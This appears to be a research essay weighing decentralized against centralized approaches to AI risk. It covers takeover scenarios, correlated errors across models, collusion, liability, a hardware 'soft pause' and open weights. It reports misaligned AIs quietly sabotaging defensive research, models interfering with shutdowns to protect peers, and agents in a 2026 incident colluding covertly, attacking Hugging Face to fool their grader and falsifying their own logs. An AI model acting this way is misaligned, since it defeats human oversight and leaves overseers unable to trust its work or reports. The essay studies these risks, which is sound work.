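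A country could also survive an attack and still lose the war. Kokotajlo pointed out that even if France's power grid and networks resisted superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones that the misaligned AI had built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested that governments might buy AI from several companies so that different systems ran different military units. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but expected it not to, because it would slow the country down in its race with China and its leaders would by then have decided that the AI was trustworthy.

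### Defenses that nobody builds

In AI 2027, no rival of comparable strength is aligned. Kokotajlo imagines that the first superintelligences are misaligned and use their lead to prevent better ones from appearing, by arranging mergers or by driving competitors out of business with superior products. Buterin had argued that a world able to cure aging would surely also have wearable devices that protect people from any infection. Kokotajlo replied that only the misaligned AIs and their derivatives would be around to develop such devices, and that they would sabotage the work wherever it threatened their plans. Demski added that they could do this without openly refusing, by failing to invent a crucial defense or producing a poor version of it.

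Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back on defensive technology without being detected. He supposed that the staff of OpenBrain, the leading American company in the scenario, wanted this technology because they did not want to die. They could ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. He admitted that a company was unlikely to do all this, and that it was unclear how much it would help.

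Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Its leaders say they care about preventing concentrations of power, so one might expect them to pioneer better corporate governance and lobby to make it compulsory. If outside experts listed the ten best measures, OpenAI would quite possibly be taking none of them. Hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what OpenAI ought to be doing. A misaligned AI could likewise make a show of funding every kind of defensive project except those that would stop it.

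One idea missing from the AI's list would prove little, because honest experts disagree and even an honest AI would leave out many of their ideas. The staff should worry, though, if the AI kept proposing good defenses against criminals and terrorists but kept overlooking those that would work against itself.

Finnveden thought the outcome depended on how many people demanded answers. If the US government and most of civil society demanded governance reforms from OpenAI, they would probably get some, while a few nonprofits would not. He thought OpenBrain's staff had the stronger kind of leverage over their AI, like the government and civil society in his example. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one where a few junior employees were suspicious while the leaders trusted the AI and worried about China, competitors and terrorists.

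Davidson's test therefore depends on people running it while they still have doubts. It is inexpensive, because a government could commission the experts' list today and compare it with what several companies' models propose. The comparison would reveal an important defense that only one company's AI left out, but it fails if they all leave out the same thing.

### The chance that one AI is on our side

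Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a world in which each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak and act for people. They tentatively think the second outcome is safer, and they point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

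If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If the developers use such similar methods that the ten are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is only 10 percent, the same as with a single AI. If the AIs are equally likely to be independent or to share one outcome, the chance is about 38 percent. With fifty AIs, at least one is almost certain to be aligned if they are independent, but the chance is still 10 percent if they are all aligned or all misaligned.

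One may also be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and the odds change quickly with its size:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | If they are independent | If they succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 10% |
| Two | 26% | 10% |
| Three | 7% | 10% |

If people need three aligned AIs, ten independent systems are worse than one. The case for many AIs therefore depends on the offense-defense balance. A lone aligned AI facing nine misaligned ones of equal strength has a tenth of the total resources, and can hold out against all nine only if attacking takes about nine times the resources that defending does. Even if it holds out, the fighting could be terrible, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity might become a civilian casualty of a long war among AIs.

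### What different developers' models have in common

Researchers have measured whether different companies' models make the same mistakes, but not whether they would be misaligned together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so models' errors may become less independent as AI improves.

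This weakens plural AI advocates' hope that developers can use their AIs to check one another's. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It overrated models from its own company more.

They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of that agreement is reasonable, since all the models saw the same weak applications. But if these models were guarding 20 laboratories, a request that fooled one would be much more likely to fool the others than if their errors were independent.

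Models from different companies also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests three possible causes: the companies train on much of the same internet text, they refine their models with similar human feedback, and the models share a basic design.

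Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a flaw, because most models will get a hard question wrong, just as most students would. How much of the overlap counts as a shared flaw depends on how much one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with that assumption, and with the choice of models and questions.

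These are also errors of knowledge and judgment, and a model can be wrong about history without seeking power, so evidence about behavior is more relevant. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments on eight models from six American and Chinese developers, all of which sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, for instance by interfering with a shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' possible explanations, which include patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". The first would fit Demski's objection to Buterin that even thousands of AI companies would all train with similar methods and data.

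The 65 percent figure is therefore too optimistic for today's developers, though nobody knows by how much. Developers can also reduce the correlation. Even with a somewhat weaker model, a developer that trained on different data or tried a different approach to alignment would add more protection than another company using the usual methods.

### Dividing the spoils

Several misaligned AIs might still restrain one another if they had different goals. Finnveden thinks they would more likely cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide the resources. A commenter, GideonF, objected that one AI might do better by siding with humanity. With three AIs, each conspirator could expect a third of the future's resources, while humanity might promise 80 percent to an AI that helped defeat the other two.

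Davidson argues that people can make offers to AIs openly and back them with legal institutions that they mean to keep. An AI that is breaking the law and lying to seize power can make less credible promises, and successful revolutionaries often turn on one another. A single defector could expose the others, and the offer might not have to be large if the AI valued each additional share much less than the last.

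The reward needed to get an AI to expose a takeover plot depends on how many AIs are in it. Suppose ten equally strong AIs think a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success and would split the world evenly. Each can expect 5 percent of the world. If people offer 10 percent to an AI that exposes the plot, and it thinks there is a 60 percent chance they would honor the offer, the offer is worth 6 percent and the AI should accept. If there were only two conspirators, each could expect 25 percent, and the same offer would fail. It would also fail with ten copies of one AI that all wanted the same outcome. No copy would care which one got the resources, so each would value the plot at 50 percent of the world.

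Other commenters doubted that people could make such a deal. Thane Ruthenis argued that people cannot enforce a bargain with a superintelligence or check that it is keeping its side, and that any checking tool it supplied would contain a trap. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share, and put the chance below half even if the offer would prevent a takeover. The AIs could also arrange for each to keep some leverage over the others afterwards, so that they would not need to trust anyone's promises. Once AIs passed some level of capability, people could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

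Davidson replied that some evidence might stay simple enough for people to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's control, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. But he conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not. His proposal looks most promising before then, when the AIs still make mistakes and people can still follow the evidence. The proposal requires someone with authority to decide in advance what to offer and to make the promise believable.

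Developers can also make collusion harder. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies methods that regulators use against cartels to groups of AI agents. Collusion is easier among agents that are alike, meet repeatedly and have compatible goals. Copies of one model are especially likely to settle on the same plan without discussing it, because each can guess which plan the others will find obvious. The paper recommends mixing agents from different developers, moving them between groups, and regularly adding new agents that have not learned the others' habits.

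### What OpenAI's agents did for one another

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents cooperating against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The report is based on six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

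Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

The agents gave more help than self-interest would explain. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent joined in quickly. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the others. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers". The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7 percent of the records examined, always on a small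 scale.

This is strong evidence that copies can cooperate without anyone arranging it, and that keeping agents apart is harder than it looks. It is weaker evidence about Finnveden's scenario. The agents ran on more than one model, but OpenAI made all of them. They faced the same kind of test and would all benefit from a way to fool the grader, so they had nothing to divide and no reason to betray one another. Nobody offered a reward for reporting the plan. The incident doesn't show whether another developer's agents would have joined, stayed out or reported it. A laboratory could test this by putting several companies' models in one closed environment, giving some of them a reason to cooperate against the rules and others a reason to report it.

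Kapoor and Narayanan blame the incident mostly on missing precautions, but Cotra is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that a group of agents could secretly keep itself running inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch it. In late August, she thought frontier agents would probably be able to start this within six months. The July agents were trying to deceive a grading program and made little effort to hide from people, so she is not sure the next warning will be as clear.

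When an AI company uses copies of its own model to monitor its agents, the copies might help the agents. A competitor's model would at least not be a copy, although the research on shared errors suggests it would miss some of the same things. It would also need to read the company's internal records, which few companies are likely to allow unless required to.

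## How much central control the decentralized strategies need

Someone would have to enforce a rule that made AI companies open their records to a competitor's model. Leading advocates of decentralization accept some central power of this kind. Buterin writes in *d/acc* that centralized control is a spectrum, and his own proposals fall at several points on it. According to cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he also wants mandatory diffusion of technology to stop governments and corporations from accumulating too much power. Only an authority able to compel the leading companies could do this, so the useful question is what a central authority may do and who can stop it.

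### Liability

Buterin prefers regulation that does not require officials to predict which AI will be dangerous. He criticizes SB-1047, a failed California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. He did not share many opponents' view that it threatened open-source AI, but he thought it was too closely tied to the technology of its year. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon trained a top-quality model for a reported $6 million, and newer models moved much of the cost from training to use.

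Under liability, courts make someone pay after an AI causes harm. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Users who had to pay for damage would prefer tools that follow instructions to systems that pursue their own aims. Some users are poor or anonymous, so he would also accept liability for deployers, who run AI as a service, and for developers.

He also suggests making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause catastrophic harm. This would give every laboratory and data center a reason to improve its security, whoever the attacker was. Suppose a laboratory's DNA-synthesis machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping an AI cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, and a laboratory liable for all of it would spend heavily on protection. But a laboratory worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected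 loss is only $5,000 a year. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would restore the incentive, if insurers were willing to sell it.

Liability also doesn't cover armed forces. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely culprit if superintelligence causes a disaster, and that any government writing safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. A pause that depended on legal orders would have the same weakness, since officials could keep granting exemptions. He therefore looks for a pause that hardware enforces on everyone.

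### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add a "soft pause". Manufacturers would put a secure chip in all industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. Each week, the chip would check for new digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The machine would run for another week only if all three had signed.

The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so nobody could keep an army's computers running while everyone else's stopped. The chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This would make it difficult to authorize machines in secret.

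In ordinary weeks the bodies would sign and developers would hardly notice. If a near-superintelligent AI began doing things that risked catastrophe, the bodies would stop signing for a year or two, with the aim of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Buterin thinks a cut that large could decide whether people defeat a runaway AI, and that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

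Because all three signatures are necessary, any one body can stop the machines. Suppose each body independently has a 2 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as blackmail or a political quarrel, and a 60 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency. Changing the number of signatures required changes the risks:

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
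|---|---|---|
| All three (Buterin's rule) | 6% | 94% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 65% |
| Any one | Almost 0% | 22% |

Buterin's rule makes a pause easy to start. An AI that wanted to keep running would have to fool or coerce all three bodies, but an extortionist could threaten the world's data centers through just one body.

The plan also needs years of preparation, because existing hardware has no such chip. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new hardware had the lock, locked machines would make up 90 percent of the total after a little over three years. A pause would stop many of the defenders' AIs as well, so people would have to rely on small models, manual controls and equipment such as air filters.

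Buterin contrasts this with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits on its AI hardware. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. He calls both liability and the soft pause temporary, since ordinary computers will eventually be able to do what only industrial hardware can do now.

### A hegemon like the Security Council

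Kokotajlo wants international regulation, which would also be a central power, but he says it is "one hegemon" only in about the sense that the UN Security Council is. Noah Weinberger, a commenter on his post, objected that the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. The United States and China, which are both racing to build AGI, are permanent members.

A Security Council veto blocks action, so it protects whoever is already building dangerous AI. Under Buterin's plan, a veto causes a pause, because the machines stop unless the bodies agree. The harder step is persuading governments to accept a system in which the machines stop by default.

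Kokotajlo and five co-authors have since described a detailed agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend this plan, called Plan A, but do not predict that governments will follow it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that would let both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

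The United States and China would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country cheated, the other could cut off the messages and bomb the cheating country's data centers.

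Forethought sympathizes with Plan A but worries about what happens if the deal fails. The plan pauses software progress while computing power keeps growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks after a hundredfold increase and less than a day after a ten-thousandfold increase.

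Governments would then have very little time to detect cheating, and might not want to respond. If the United States cheated, China could not destroy the American data centers without losing its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the Americans could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could decide to strike without human approval. This would speed up the response, but governments would be relying on an AI with control of bombs to protect them from untrustworthy AI.

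Buterin's pause would not require bombing, but the bodies whose signatures it depends on would face similar pressure. The more the economy relied on AI, the more they would lose by withholding a signature.

Buterin and Kokotajlo still disagree about what the central authority is for. Buterin wants it to give society time to build defenses, after which people should depend on it much less. Kokotajlo thinks that attack generally beats defense with AI, but that regulation could probably still work by making sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. If governments abandoned the agreement, Kokotajlo's plan would lose its main protection, but Buterin's defenses might still protect people.

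### From safety measure to leverage

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an example of an individual government using control over AI. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before letting any foreigner, including those working legally in the United States, use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

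The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' full hacking abilities. But the government published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Two weeks later it exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for the more specialized model. Anthropic restored international access to the other model on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

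A government that can restore access selectively can ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership. Countries can feel this pressure without losing access. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

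The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI controls to provoke a similar search for alternatives, even among allies. However, almost no country can afford to train a frontier model, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise other countries to combine protections such as negotiated guarantees of access, at least two independent suppliers, computing facilities shared among themselves, and open-weight models kept at home as a fallback.

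The June order is a single case, and Woodward and Rogoyski generalize from it cautiously, but it shows why the design of a control matters. The Commerce Department could single out foreigners, and under Plan A China could single out American data centers. Buterin's signatures would work for everyone or for no one, so a government could not use them to punish one country, though it might threaten to stop everyone.

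### Open weights as the hard case

Open-weight models give governments and small organizations an AI that no supplier can withdraw. They can also help defenders directly. CFR's *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the company. Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that public weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories. Even Kokotajlo agreed with him that treating open source as bad is becoming riskier.

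A release is permanent, however, so its danger depends on what the model can do. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

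British and American government testers examined one of the strongest open-weight models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
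| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help from those models. Kimi K3 was clearly behind at hacking, but it could sometimes carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network. Its own safeguards did not stop it from trying.

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the letter's argument that a few closed models create single points of failure, and that outsiders cannot detect when such models go wrong. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.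 But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's condition might soon exclude the best of them.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both prevent catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any model under any circumstances. This seems right if some models could cause a catastrophe that defenses cannot stop. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers may release more capable models as they demonstrate that doing so is safe. Someone would have to evaluate the demonstrations, and an American evaluator could not bind a Chinese company without an international agreement.

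A model that is safe when released may also become dangerous later. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, discussing *AI 2040*, pointed out that people could use newly published techniques to improve open-weight models they already have. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research would make this easier.

Buterin's soft pause would offer some protection at first. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, and a pause would stop most installations of that size once their hardware had the lock. The protection would weaken as smaller machines became able to run equally capable models. EconoTimes reports that Buterin has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights between countries so that no single organization could easily control them all. Unlike publishing the weights, this could let the countries stop using the model if it proved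 dangerous. But it would not give each country an independent fallback, which many want from open weights.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Governments could disperse power and then find that attackers have the advantage, or centralize it when defenses would have held. Let *o* be the chance that attackers have the advantage somewhere that a single defeat would be final. Let *d* be the chance that dispersing power in that situation leads to a permanent catastrophe, and *c* the chance that centralizing leads to one, through tyranny or a misaligned central AI. Centralizing carries the risk *c* whether or not attackers have the advantage. If dispersed power is safe when defense holds, dispersing is the better choice when

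*o* × *d* < *c*.

If *d* is 80 percent and *c* is 20 percent, dispersing is safer as long as *o* is below 25 percent. If people could notice and correct half of the mistaken dispersals in time, *d* would fall to 40 percent and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. If instead they could correct half of the disasters that centralizing would cause, *c* would fall to 10 percent and the threshold to 12.5 percent. Whether dispersing is safer therefore depends as much on which mistakes people can correct as on the offense-defense balance.

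| Arrangement | Spreading power later | Centralizing power later |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Already done | Impossible for the released weights |
| Several companies with closed models | Companies can publish weights or sell access | Governments can license or merge the companies |
| One project with a small lead | Governments can share its models or split it up | Already done |
| One project with a decisive lead | Possible only if those in charge agree | Already done |

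Having several companies with closed models leaves the most choices open. But defenders without an open-weight model depend on suppliers who can cut them off. The arrangement also does not last by itself, because one company may gain a decisive lead or another may publish a dangerous model.

Forethought applies similar reasoning to Plan A. If governments begin by limiting computing power and allowing slow progress in software, they can add computing power later, but few people will want to destroy huge numbers of data centers once they are built. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, so it favors starting with the one that is easier to change.

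### Does keeping options open avoid the choice?

RAND, an American research organization, made flexibility the basis of a national strategy in 2026. Clark summarizes its "Freedom of Action" plan, which would have the United States spend now on AI safety, public preparedness, and technology for monitoring AI and verifying agreements. RAND considers seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global moratorium, and reliance on markets. The best choice depends on five things nobody knows:

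- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to restrain development
- whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage
- whether governments can suppress other AI programs

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave decision-makers with as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

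This is good advice about spending, because safety research, resilience and ways to verify agreements are useful under most of the seven strategies. It does not settle what to do about open weights. Once a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, governments can no longer keep that model scarce, so waiting for more evidence amounts to allowing publication. Banning publication in the meantime would let governments keep it scarce but would require central control immediately.

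Preserving one country's options may also reduce another's. Freedom of Action aims to secure American geopolitical advantage as well as humanity's survival, and the June order kept Washington's options open by limiting those of its allies. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* discusses this kind of conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone and reasons that come from a particular role. A president has special duties to Americans, but a worldwide catastrophe would be bad whoever suffered it. Nagel thinks that both kinds of reason are legitimate and that no argument can remove the tension between them.

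Some options exist only if governments prepare for them early. For governments to be able to call a soft pause in 2030, chipmakers would have to start installing the locks within months, before anyone knows whether a pause will be necessary.
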